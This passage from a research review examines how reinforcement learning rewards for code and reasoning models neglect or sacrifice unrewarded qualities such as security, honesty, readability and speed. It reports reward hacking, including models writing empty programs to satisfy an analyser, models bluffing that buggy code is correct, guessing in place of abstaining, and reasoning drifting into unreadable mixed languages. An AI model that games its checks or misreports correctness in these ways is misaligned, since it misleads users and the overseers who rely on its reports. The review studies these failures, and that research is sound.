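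The researchers found that the usual benchmarks were too simple for code quality to vary much, so they used 200 Python problems generated for the purpose. They trained three small models on these problems, each with and without the quality term in the reward.

| | Quality, without → with the term | Tests passed, without → with the term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
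| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

Qwen and Llama gained quality without losing correctness, so they had room to improve. OLMo, the smallest and weakest of the three, lost more than a quarter of its passes. The reward's weights encourage trading correctness for quality. A program that fails every test but triggers no finding gets 0.7, while one that passes every test with a single medium-severity finding (weight 2.5) gets 0.64. OLMo's lost passes lowered its reward by 0.026, but its better quality score raised it by 0.037. A stronger model can get both parts of the reward, but clean code may be easier for a weak model to learn than correct code.

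A higher score from an analyser doesn't guarantee better code, so Robeyns and Aitchison asked people to choose between pairs of programs without knowing which model wrote each one. The raters preferred the quality-trained Qwen model's program in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. Its code was also shorter on average, although the reward didn't include length. Because the score merges four qualities, an improvement in one could hide a decline in another. The comparison also omits the models' scores before training, so it shows that quality could be added to two of them with little sacrifice, but not whether training on tests had lowered their quality.

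### Security and type checks against the starting model

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, report results for every model needed for the comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder at 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with PPO, a predecessor of GRPO that compares each answer's reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average. Their reward, ReaL, is the average of two scores: the share of unit tests passed, and an analyser score that is 1 if the analyser finds no defects and 0 otherwise. Code that doesn't run gets a reward of −1. They also tried versions of the reward that used only the tests or only the analyser.

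They used three sets of tasks:

- SafeSQL has 85 test tasks that involve database queries. The danger is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary input. A program is safe if it sends the input separately, through placeholders in the query, and unsafe if it pastes the input into the query's text.
- SecCodePLT+ has 164 test tasks that cover 17 kinds of security weakness.
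- APPS+ has 519 algorithmic problems. Its analyser is MyPy, which looks for missing type annotations, mismatched types and similar obstacles to maintenance.

The table shows the results for the largest model. The shares of passing programs are calculated from the published rates.

| | Starting model | Tests only | Tests and analyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL: pass all tests | 65% | 87% | 86% |
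| SafeSQL: no defect, of passing programs | 91% | 4% | 100% |
| SecCodePLT+: pass all tests | 30% | 78% | 76% |
| SecCodePLT+: no defect, of passing programs | 37% | 37% | 81% |
| APPS+: pass all tests | 59% | 67% | 67% |
| APPS+: no defect, of passing programs | 18% | 18% | 93% |

On SecCodePLT+ and APPS+, these figures are what we would expect from neglect. Training on tests raised the pass rate, by a factor of 2.6 in one case, but did not change the share of passing programs that were clean, as the ideal optimum for a pass/fail reward would not. Adding the analyser then raised that share greatly, while the pass rate fell by two points on SecCodePLT+ and did not fall on APPS+. The smaller models show the same pattern on APPS+. On SecCodePLT+ their clean share fell from 39% to 27% at 3 billion parameters and from 29% to 12% at 0.5 billion, but they passed so few tasks before training that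 both declines are within noise.

The SafeSQL results are very different. Training with only tests as the reward almost eliminated safe queries at every model size, which neglect can't account for. Among passing programs, the share that were safe fell from 49% to 3% in the smallest model, 45% to 7% in the middle one and 91% to 4% in the largest.

Narrowing can't explain the decline either, at least in the largest model, because narrowing favours the more common style and 75 of that model's 85 programs were safe before training. Of those 75 safe programs, 50 passed, compared with 5 of the 10 unsafe ones, but this comparison mixes different tasks, and training responds mainly to differences between attempts at the same task. Safety declined at three model sizes, which suggests that pasted queries had some consistent advantage. They may be easier to get running, since the safe style needs placeholders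 and values that match in number and order.

Whatever the advantage was, it had nearly vanished by the end of training. The largest model passed 73 of 85 tasks when its reward included security and 74 when it didn't. So small a difference suggests correlated change rather than sacrifice, but 85 tasks are too few to rule out a loss of one or two percentage points. Under a weak KL penalty, an advantage that small can nearly eliminate the competing style. Tests-only training may therefore have given up nearly all of the model's security for a gain too small to detect. The smallest model's progress under the combined reward fits this account. In an example from Yao and colleagues, it switched to placeholders before it wrote a query that returned the right rows.

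In eight of the nine combinations of model and task set, the pass rate with the analyser was no more than three points below the rate without it. The exception was the smallest model on SecCodePLT+, where the pass rate dropped from 73% to 59%. On APPS+, the same model's pass rate was higher with the analyser (31%) than without it (25%). These results and OLMo's losses suggest that a real trade-off is more likely with weak models, though not on every kind of task.

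As Kadam points out, ReaL's evaluation uses the same analysers as its reward, so a model that learned to satisfy the analyser without writing safer code would still score well. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) used ReaL's analyser as the security part of a GRPO reward, alongside unit tests, and measured on separate tasks how often programs were both correct and secure. For a model with 3 billion parameters, that rate eventually fell while the training reward kept rising. A reward from SecCodePRM, a model trained to score security, had the same problem, and averaging it with the analyser's didn't solve it.

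This objection doesn't apply to the fall from 91% to 4% on SafeSQL, because the tests-only model never trained against the analyser. The analyser probably does flag some safe programs, because Yao and colleagues designed it to miss as few vulnerabilities as possible and to recognise protective steps conservatively. But false alarms could explain a fall that large only if they became far more common during training.

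### Other security rewards

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, had no unit tests for their 24,000 training prompts because writing them would have cost too much. Instead, they rewarded code that a trained model judged free of vulnerabilities and whose length and structure stayed close to what the starting model would have written. Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters had the following average results on two security benchmarks:

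| | Secure | Functional score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.6% | 57.3% |
| Full reward | 54.0% | 56.3% |
| Reward without the vulnerability term | 48.1% | 59.7% |

Without the security term, security ended almost where it began. This neglect is unsurprising, because the rest of the reward pulls the model back towards its own earlier code. With the term, security rose by six points, and the functional score was 3.4 points lower than without it. That could be a small sacrifice, but the full reward also raised scores on two general coding benchmarks, from 79.9% to 82.7% on HumanEval+ and from 65.0% to 67.5% on MBPP+. Half of the functional score comes from a language model's rating of the code, so a difference of a few points is hard to interpret.

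How much functionality a model loses seems to depend more on the training method than on security itself. On the same model, SafeCoder, which fine-tunes on secure examples, reduced the functional score from 57.3% to 40.4%, and ProSec, which trains on preferences between vulnerable and repaired code, reduced it to 37.2%. Neither method raised average security by more than a point.

In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) reward the particular tokens that make a program secure. A vulnerability often depends on a few characters, and a single score for the whole program does little to identify them. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder to find and repair vulnerabilities, then ran PPO with a second model marking the secure tokens. On C and C++ tasks from the benchmark CWEval, the share of programs that were both correct and secure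 rose from 28.9% to 38.5%. Scores for general coding ability rose by 3.6 points on one benchmark and didn't change on another.

Ordinary PPO, without the fine-tuning or the token rewards, lowered the CWEval score from 28.9% to 26.9%. Quan and colleagues attribute the drop to training without an explicit security objective, but the evidence for this is weak. The percentages are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, which would make the drop a single task. Ordinary PPO also raised the scores on two benchmarks that check only security, from 75.9% to 84.5% and from 61.9% to 65.8%.

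*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a reward that combines test results with findings from Bandit, a security scanner for Python. On a small held-out set, only one of its variants passed any tests while staying free of Bandit findings, which is too little success to show whether rewarding security makes code less correct.

### Correctness that the tests miss

A test suite can also omit part of correctness itself, because some wrong programs pass. In a preregistered experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on tests from MBPP, a set of short Python problems, with training on tests from MBPP+, which checks the same problems more thoroughly. Before training, it samples programs from the starting model and flags those that pass the MBPP tests but fail the MBPP+ tests.

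Each flagged program earned full reward whenever the model wrote it, which gave the model an incentive to write more of them. Yet the share of outputs that were wrong but rewarded stayed flat during training on the looser suite, and models improved on their starting point with either suite. At the ideal optimum, the share of wrong programs that pass would have grown by the same factor as the share of correct ones. Narrowing may explain why this didn't happen, if correct solutions were the more common way to pass.

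### Rewards for quality alone

Correctness can also be the quality the reward leaves out. In early trials, Yao and colleagues rewarded only the absence of defects, and the model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which gave the analyser no code to find faults in. Kadam cites a case in which practically empty output received a Maintainability Index of 100%, and concludes that the reinforcement learning methods that avoid this problem combine the quality reward with one for correctness.

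This collapse doesn't always happen. In the later runs on APPS+ with only the analyser as reward, the smallest model's pass rate dropped from 20% to 4% while 99.8% of its programs became free of defects. The largest model reached 94% defect-free code and still passed 56% of the tasks, compared with 59% before training. A capable model could satisfy the analyser by adding type annotations to programs it could already write, so it could earn the reward without sacrificing much correctness.

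Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Execution* that, in one case, a quality reward produced more correct code than a test reward. They studied diffusion models, which write a program by repeatedly refining all of it instead of writing one token at a time. The model DiffuCoder solved 53.9% of problems on the HumanEval benchmark when trained with a reward for test results, and 67.1% when trained with a reward for its score from Pylint, a checker for errors and style in Python. A problem counted as solved only if three separate attempts all passed. The gains on two other benchmarks were under one point.

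Most of that advantage probably reflects a weakness of the test reward. DiffuCoder failed nearly every training problem, so almost all its attempts received the same test reward. Rewarding output from which a program could be extracted brought HumanEval to 65.2%, almost as high as the Pylint reward did. While a model is still failing most tasks, undefined names and broken control flow are both quality defects and reasons for failure, so correctness and this kind of quality improve together. They may stop improving together once programs work and the remaining warnings concern style.

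### Side effects on other qualities

These experiments mostly measure the pass rate and the quality they reward. None tests, for example, whether rewarding security makes code slower or rewarding speed makes it harder to read. Kadam finds the same gap throughout the field. Of 124 studies that train models to write better code, 114 measure correctness but only 15 measure a quality other than their target. Across all 628 studies in the review, including those that change the prompt or repair code afterwards, 70 measure such a quality. Kadam calls evidence on trade-offs between security, speed and readability "almost absent". A developer who adds one quality to the reward may therefore create a new set of omitted qualities.

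Kadam's own experiments partly fill the gap. They include reinforcement learning on a combined reward from tests and analysers for two versions of Google's open model Gemma 4, with 31 and 26 billion parameters. Compared with a single answer from the untrained model, the trained models' code had about 14 and 15 fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines. Kadam then drew four answers per task from the trained and untrained models and chose the best with the same analyser-based ranking. The trained models still had fewer warnings, but their code was no less complex, and it was no more often both correct and secure in tests that included real exploits. The analysers don't measure these qualities, and the combined reward didn't clearly improve or harm them.

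The effect on correctness differed between the two models. On HumanEval+, the 26-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than before training, though within the margin of error, and the other model's score fell by 8 to 11 points. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training caused losses in the same range on that model, so the combined reward is not clearly the cause. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ends, neither model's pass rate changed by more than the margin of error, about six points.

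## Experiments in which an unrewarded quality costs reward

Most models lost few or no passes when security or type checks were added to the reward. A loss is harder to avoid when the quality and the reward require conflicting choices. For example, a model that gives one answer must either guess or admit that it doesn't know, and a model penalized for every token has to choose between explaining its work and saving tokens.

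### Guessing or admitting failure

Under a pass/fail reward, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with any chance of being right earns more than 0 on average. Suppose a model abstains in one of eight attempts and guesses in the other seven, twice correctly. GRPO gives each correct guess an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six attempts −0.58. The seven guesses average +0.08, so training makes guessing more common and abstaining rarer. The same incentive applies to a coding agent that could either report a failure or submit a doubtful patch.

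Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics with PPO, then tested them on unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a missing number. Every model refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The training problems all had answers, so the models had never lost reward for refusing an unanswerable question. They presumably learned to stop refusing on problems where a guess sometimes earned reward, and carried the habit over to questions where no guess could be right.

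Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only refusals on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy stayed at 72% on one set of ordinary problems, but fell from 90% to 85% on another and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems. Two other models also recovered, while the smallest hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data. At 50%, one model's average accuracy dropped by about ten points. Flawed data may explain part of these losses. About 13% of a sample of the unanswerable problems failed a human check, and if some of those still had an answer, the reward penalized the model for finding it.

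It is less certain that reinforcement learning is what makes models stop abstaining. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted the factual questions that models left unanswered. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on questions that every model in a family attempted.

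| | Not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
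| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

At both Qwen sizes, SFT alone removed nearly all the abstentions, and the models trained with reinforcement learning abstained about as rarely. However, the SFT examples came from DeepSeek-R1, so the Qwen models may have copied behavior that R1 learned through reinforcement learning. The 14-billion-parameter model attempted about 1,000 more questions after SFT. Most of the extra answers were probably wrong, since the original model got only one in eight of the questions it attempted right. Calibration got worse at 14 billion parameters, hardly changed between the first and last 32-billion-parameter models, and improved a good deal from DeepSeek-V3 to R1.

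A developer can reward abstention directly. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) assign a reward of 1 to a success, 0 to an error, and an intermediate value c to a safe fallback, such as abstaining or undoing one's changes. The best policy then makes an attempt only when its chance of success is above c. Ordinary training often failed to find that policy. In a maze with a distant goal and an easily reached safe square, GRPO with c = 0.4 soon trained the agent to go to the safe square every time. With a similar algorithm, training with c = 0.1 almost eliminated the fallback, while training with any tested value from 0.3 upwards led to the fallback every time. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left for other outcomes, so a model that nearly always falls back gets almost no push to start making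 attempts again.

Their remedy is to maximise a different function of the probabilities of success and error, p_S and p_E:

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

The logarithms keep the gradient large when successes become rare or errors become nearly universal. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the error rate was 79.1% with a pass/fail reward and 8.9% with the most cautious setting, which also lowered the success rate by 3.1 points. Assuming the pass/fail model always answered, 20.9% of its answers were right, compared with about two-thirds of the answers the cautious model gave.

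The 3.1 points come from a real conflict, because a model that can't tell which of its guesses are right has to give up the right ones to avoid the wrong ones. But they are small compared with the 70-point drop in errors, and the pass/fail reward had given the model no reason to avoid most of those errors. In Minesweeper, the same method raised the success rate and lowered the error rate.

### When a bluff pays better than an honest attempt

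Models are sometimes rewarded for claims that nobody can check. A test can show that a program has a bug but not that it has none, so a model that calls a buggy program correct is rewarded whenever the tests miss the bug. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when training teaches a model to exploit this.

In one experiment, two code models judged Python functions, half of them correct and half with one planted bug. Answering "correct" always earned b. Answering "buggy" earned r if the model also supplied an input on which the function really failed, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the chance that the model finds such an input. On a buggy program, an honest attempt earns pr on average, while a bluff (answering "correct") earns b. If a share s of the group bluffs, the group's expected mean reward is sb + (1 − s)pr. The version of GRPO used in the experiment subtracts the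 group's mean reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The expected advantage is therefore (1 − s)(b − pr) for a bluff and −s(b − pr) for an honest attempt.

Every group that contains both kinds therefore favours honesty if pr/b is above 1 and bluffing if it is below 1. With b = 0.3 and a starting p of 0.735, r has to be above 0.41 for honesty to be favoured.

The table shows how often each model reported the bug in a buggy program and how often it accepted a correct one. The runs lasted 100 updates, except for Phi's run at a ratio of 1.25, which lasted 200.

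| pr/b | Qwen 3B coder: bugs reported | Correct programs accepted | Phi-3.5-mini: bugs reported | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 0.95, the Qwen model stopped reporting bugs within 20 updates. At 1.25, its bug reporting also fell to zero, although honesty earned more reward, and then began to recover. The correct programs in the training set cause this dip, because learning to answer "correct" on them makes the model give that answer on buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov show that honesty rises at a given update only if p̃r/b > 1 + κ. Here p̃ is the success rate on programs where the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the pull from the correct programs, which fades once the model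 judges those reliably. At the start of training, meeting this condition required a ratio of about 2.1 for both code models. At a ratio of 3, the models called about half of the correct programs buggy. The range that works is narrow, and each code run used a single random seed.

More training doesn't always worsen the loss of an unrewarded quality. On a logic task with the same reward structure and a ratio of 0.95, four runs became much less honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty. Training rewarded only valid proofs, so the model got better at them, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, and the ratio passed 1. Four control runs rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all four ended at 1% honesty or less. At a ratio of 0.80 or below, honest attempts disappeared before the model could get better at them. Developers can therefore reward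 honest attempts generously at first and reduce the reward once p has risen.

The models that collapsed on the logic task could still distinguish true from false. A simple classifier that Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted to the model's internal activity before training still separated the two kinds of problem well. Training made the models dishonest but left this ability intact, which makes this a clear sacrifice. But the conflict comes from the reward, not the task, because the developer chooses r and b.

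The same comparison predicts when a penalty for wrong answers will make a model abstain. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −λ and "I don't know" 0. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining if p, the probability of being right, is above λ/(1 + λ). Under the ordinary pass/fail reward, where λ = 0, this holds for any guess that has some chance of being right. At λ = 1, the guess must be more likely right than wrong. A model that solved 70% of a set of school-level problems should stop answering once λ exceeds about 2.3. The published ratios imply that it kept answering at about 2.9, slightly beyond the predicted limit, and abstained on at least 80% of the problems at about 9.

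A KL penalty may not prevent a collapse into universal abstention. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that, for a simplified model, a KL penalty discourages universal abstention less than a penalty on changes to the weights does.

### A price on every token

Under a length penalty, explaining an answer lowers the reward. In one experiment, *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-1B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 for every token. The last column of the table shows that reward, calculated from the published GSM8K results.

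| Updates | Average length | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 tokens | 53.9% | 0.147 |
| 30 | 48.2 tokens | 41.6% | 0.175 |
| 50 | 29.4 tokens | 35.6% | 0.209 |

The model's accuracy fell by a third while its reward rose at each step. The length penalty subtracted as much reward for 200 tokens as a correct answer added, so cutting 49 tokens of working raised the reward by more than the resulting 18-point drop in accuracy lowered it. A KL penalty with β = 0.04 didn't prevent this. Accuracy fell further as training continued, but with a lower penalty per token, the same change would have reduced the reward.

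In *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026), shorter answers were more often correct early in training, so a length penalty could at first remove redundant reasoning. This correlation weakened as training went on, and further shortening began to remove steps the model needed. Heavier penalties also lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

This suggests that how a penalty works matters as much as its size. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) penalizes only answers that are longer than the median correct answer in their group, and puts most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least. *SIRI* (2025) alternates phases that compress reasoning with phases that let it expand, and reports that this closes the performance gap left by earlier length-cutting methods. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) also separates compression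 from expansion, on the grounds that compression makes a model's outputs less varied while the search for better solutions needs variety. For coding agents, *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) discourages unproductive turns and aims to save tokens without resolving fewer tasks.

These results concern reasoning, and the effect on comments and input checks in the finished program may be quite different. A reasoning step can help the model pass, so a penalty has to outweigh that benefit before the step disappears. Comments and untested input checks don't help the model pass, so they should be among the first things it drops, though this is only a prediction. At 0.005 per token, a 40-token comment lowers the reward as much as a 20-point drop in the chance of passing. Applying the penalty only to reasoning tokens would remove this incentive to drop comments and checks.

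A pass/fail reward also omits brevity, and training can sacrifice it when longer answers earn more reward. *DeepSeek-R1* describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, whose reasoning grew steadily longer while its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. After about 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and performance jumped. The old limit had apparently prevented longer reasoning that would have earned reward.

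However, some growth in length earns no reward. The original GRPO averages each answer's update over its tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets a push of −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000. GRPO therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and encourages short correct answers more than long ones. This would explain the bias towards long incorrect answers in the work that Kadam cites. The smaller penalty for long wrong answers is a fault in the algorithm, not a conflict with the reward. *DAPO* removes it by giving every token in a group the same weight.

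Reasoning can also get shorter when the reward doesn't penalize length. In *From Reasoning to Code* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model learning to write Prolog shortened its reasoning early in training. The researchers restored the length by rewarding reasoning within a target range of lengths and removing the KL penalty, and longer reasoning accompanied more accurate code.

### The price of readable reasoning

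R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese, which made its reasoning hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. The language-drift theorems showed only that a reward for answers allows unreadable reasoning, while this experiment gives some idea of how much preventing it lowers the reward for answers.

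DeepSeek tested the new reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were comparable, but the score on a coding benchmark was slightly lower with the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* shows this drop as a curve and calls it slight, but gives no figure in the text. Full consistency adds 1 to the reward, the same as a correct answer, so switching 5% of the words to another language increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points.

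*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports larger losses of readability in small models trained with GRPO on GSM8K problems translated into five languages.

| Model and language | Accuracy, before → after | Words in that language, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| Llama 3B, Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
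| Llama 3B, Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |

Llama switched from Ukrainian to English between about 100 and 250 updates, just as its accuracy rose sharply. But its accuracy rose almost as much on Thai, where it mostly stayed in Thai, so the rise doesn't prove that the switch was necessary. Better evidence comes from adding a language-consistency reward, which kept the model reasoning in Ukrainian. Its accuracy then rose somewhat less. Harder problems also increased the pressure to switch languages. After 2,000 updates on GSM8K in Korean, a Qwen model still wrote 94% of its words in Korean, but with harder problems mixed in, the share was 14.5%.

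Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, provide the broadest estimate of how much accuracy models lose by reasoning in the language of the question instead of English. They trained nine models in up to 11 languages for 500 updates. Correct answers earned a bonus, half the size of the reward for correctness, for reasoning in English in some runs and in the language of the question in others. On languages seen in training, accuracy was higher with the English bonus by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The gap was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German, and for one small model on easy mathematics it was 10 points or more in some languages.

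These figures compare two readable languages, so they measure how much performance a model loses by reasoning in the user's own language, not by being readable in general. For an English speaker, a model that switches entirely to English would stay readable without losing performance. Mixing languages does seem to help in itself. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), models solved more problems on one mathematics benchmark when they could mix English and Chinese than when they had to keep to one language.

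For a given model, reasoning in the user's language does conflict with accuracy, but the conflict seems to depend on how well the model reasons in each language. In *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025), training on only 100 to 250 examples made models follow the user's language much more often but markedly reduced their accuracy. Dobler and colleagues suggest that their own gaps are smaller because their models had far more practice. Training without a language reward can therefore make the reasoning less readable, and adding one can reduce the accuracy lost by keeping it readable.

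A crude language reward may also fail to improve readability at all. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing the language reward raised accuracy, but the model answered every question in English. The full version, M-Thinker, used a detector that judged each response as a whole. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that M-Thinker often satisfied such a detector with reasoning that still contained many Chinese and English words. Counting words, as DeepSeek did, makes mixed-language reasoning less likely to pass, but it doesn't measure whether a person can follow the argument.

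### Time limits and slow programs that pass

Most programming contests fail programs that run too long, so a reward based on their tests already partly covers speed. Under a two-second limit, a program that takes 1.9 seconds earns the same reward as one that takes 0.02, unless an unusually slow run exceeds the limit. How efficient a program must be to meet the limit depends on the size of the inputs. Nested loops that remove duplicates from a list finish 2,000 items well within two seconds, but on 100,000 distinct items they make about five billion comparisons, which takes minutes in Python.

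*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "slow positive" for a correct but inefficient program that passes its tests, and attributes slow positives to weak test suites. In TACO, a widely used set of programming problems, about 40% have at most five tests. *Themis* has a language model write programs that generate valid inputs, including very large ones, and gets the expected outputs from a known solution. To limit the computation needed for training, it then cuts each suite to about 20 tests but always keeps the longest inputs, because they expose slow algorithms.

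Adding one large test input can reverse the incentive. In the earlier example, the fast algorithm passed 70% of the time and the nested loops 90%, so training favoured the loops by 20 points. If one test is too large for the loops, they never pass, and training favours the fast algorithm by 70 points. The pass rate falls at first because programs that used to pass now fail, but the model has lost no ability. It also now gets the practice it needs to remove the bugs from the fast algorithm.

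With the best test-writing model, the reduced suites caught 94.7% of a set of wrong programs, compared with 89.3% for TACO's own tests. Ye and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO and no KL penalty. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, rose from 15.9% to 18.7% with the original tests and to 20.1% with the new ones. When the model was trained on another dataset with much weaker tests, rewards quickly approached 1, which left almost no advantage to learn from, and the score reached only 16.4%.

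These gains don't show that training on the original tests had made the model's code slower. The new suites also reject more programs that give wrong answers, and Ye and colleagues measured pass rates, not the running times of the trained models' programs. It is unknown whether slow programs become more common as training on weak tests continues. But where a slow algorithm passes only because every test input is small, the tests are at fault, and adding a larger input corrects them. To get programs faster than the time limit requires, developers have to tighten the limit or reward running time directly, as Jing and colleagues did.

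## What deployed code models show

Outsiders can't run these experiments on the models that most people use, because laboratories don't publish the rewards they train with and the starting points of closed models are private. Researchers instead compare finished models with one another or with human programmers. If training sacrifices a quality, passing programs from stronger models should show less of it than those from weaker models, and if training only neglects it, they should show about as much. This is weak evidence, because stronger models also differ in size, data and fine-tuning, and outsiders don't know how much of their strength came from reinforcement learning.

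### Cleaner and safer with capability, but no faster

In October 2026, Kadam compared programs that thirteen current models wrote in response to a single request. The table shows six of the models. The pass rate comes from recent programming contests and the other columns from separate tasks. The speed score is based on the number of processor instructions used on demanding inputs, and a higher score means faster code.

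| | Contest pass rate | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | Security warnings per 1,000 lines | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 21.4 | 3.4 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.4% | 21.1 | 3.4 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 61.7% | 24.1 | 3.8 | 78.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 41.1% | 26.1 | 4.4 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.7% | 26.5 | 4.5 | 78.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.9% | 29.2 | 5.1 | 79.4 |

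Across all thirteen models, the contest pass rate correlates at −0.96 with maintainability warnings and −0.97 with security warnings. The trend is not steep, though. From gpt-oss-120b to Claude Opus 5.5, the pass rate triples, while maintainability warnings fall by 27% and security warnings by 34%. Kadam counted warnings in every program, including those that didn't work, so warnings in weaker models' broken code may account for some of the improvement.

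Neither sacrifice nor plain neglect predicts an improvement. Correct programs may happen to be cleaner, in which case the improvement would be a correlated change, or stronger models may have learned from better code in pretraining. Laboratories may also reward quality directly. Kadam's survey of model releases shows that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published scores on FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades code quality as well as correctness. A developer that measures a quality can also train for it, so it is uncertain which qualities the reward still omits for the newest models.

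The trend also depends on the measure. Kadam cites a 2026 audit in which more capable models wrote more bloated code whose parts depended more heavily on one another.

Speed shows no trend with the contest pass rate. The correlation is only 0.22 for the speed score and 0.15 for a second measure of efficiency. Neglect would produce roughly this result if training rewarded speed only up to a time limit.

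One result points towards sacrifice. On EffiBench-X, which compares the running times of a model's programs with those of a human expert's in six languages, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48%, while three much weaker open models scored 57% to 62%. Programs that fail their tests score zero, so the stronger model's higher correctness should have helped it. But the comparison covers only four models, and running times are noisy. In one study that Kadam cites, they varied by about 12% between runs, compared with 0.03% for instruction counts. By instruction count, Opus falls within the range of the other three.

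Stronger models produce faster code when speed is the task. The benchmarks GSO and SWE-fficiency give an agent a real repository containing slow code and compare the agent's speed-up with an expert's.

| | GSO, tasks solved | SWE-fficiency, share of the expert's speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21% | 54% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 11% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4% | 9% |

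Across the thirteen models, these scores correlate at 0.95 and 0.98 with success on DeepSWE, a benchmark of general repository work. Models' ability to speed up code has apparently grown, but the code they write by default has not become faster. That strengthens the case for neglect, although a weak model may fail on these benchmarks because it can't navigate a large codebase. Incentives also can't explain the whole shortfall, since the best model achieves only about half of the expert's speed-up even when speed is the task.

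### Working code with security holes

The largest gap between working code and good code is in security. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of features from real repositories that human developers first wrote with a vulnerability and later fixed. The agent must write each feature from a description that leaves out the security concern, as a user unaware of the danger would. Separate tests check that the feature works and that the attack fails.

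Kadam ran all thirteen models on SusVibes. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates, on the assumption that every solution counted as secure also works.

| | Working | Secure | Working but insecure | Secure, of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 56.5% | 38.1% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.2% | 50.1% | 40.1% | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.4% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 50% |
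| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 72.4% | 29.1% | 43.3% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.6% | 5.9% | 26.8% | 18% |

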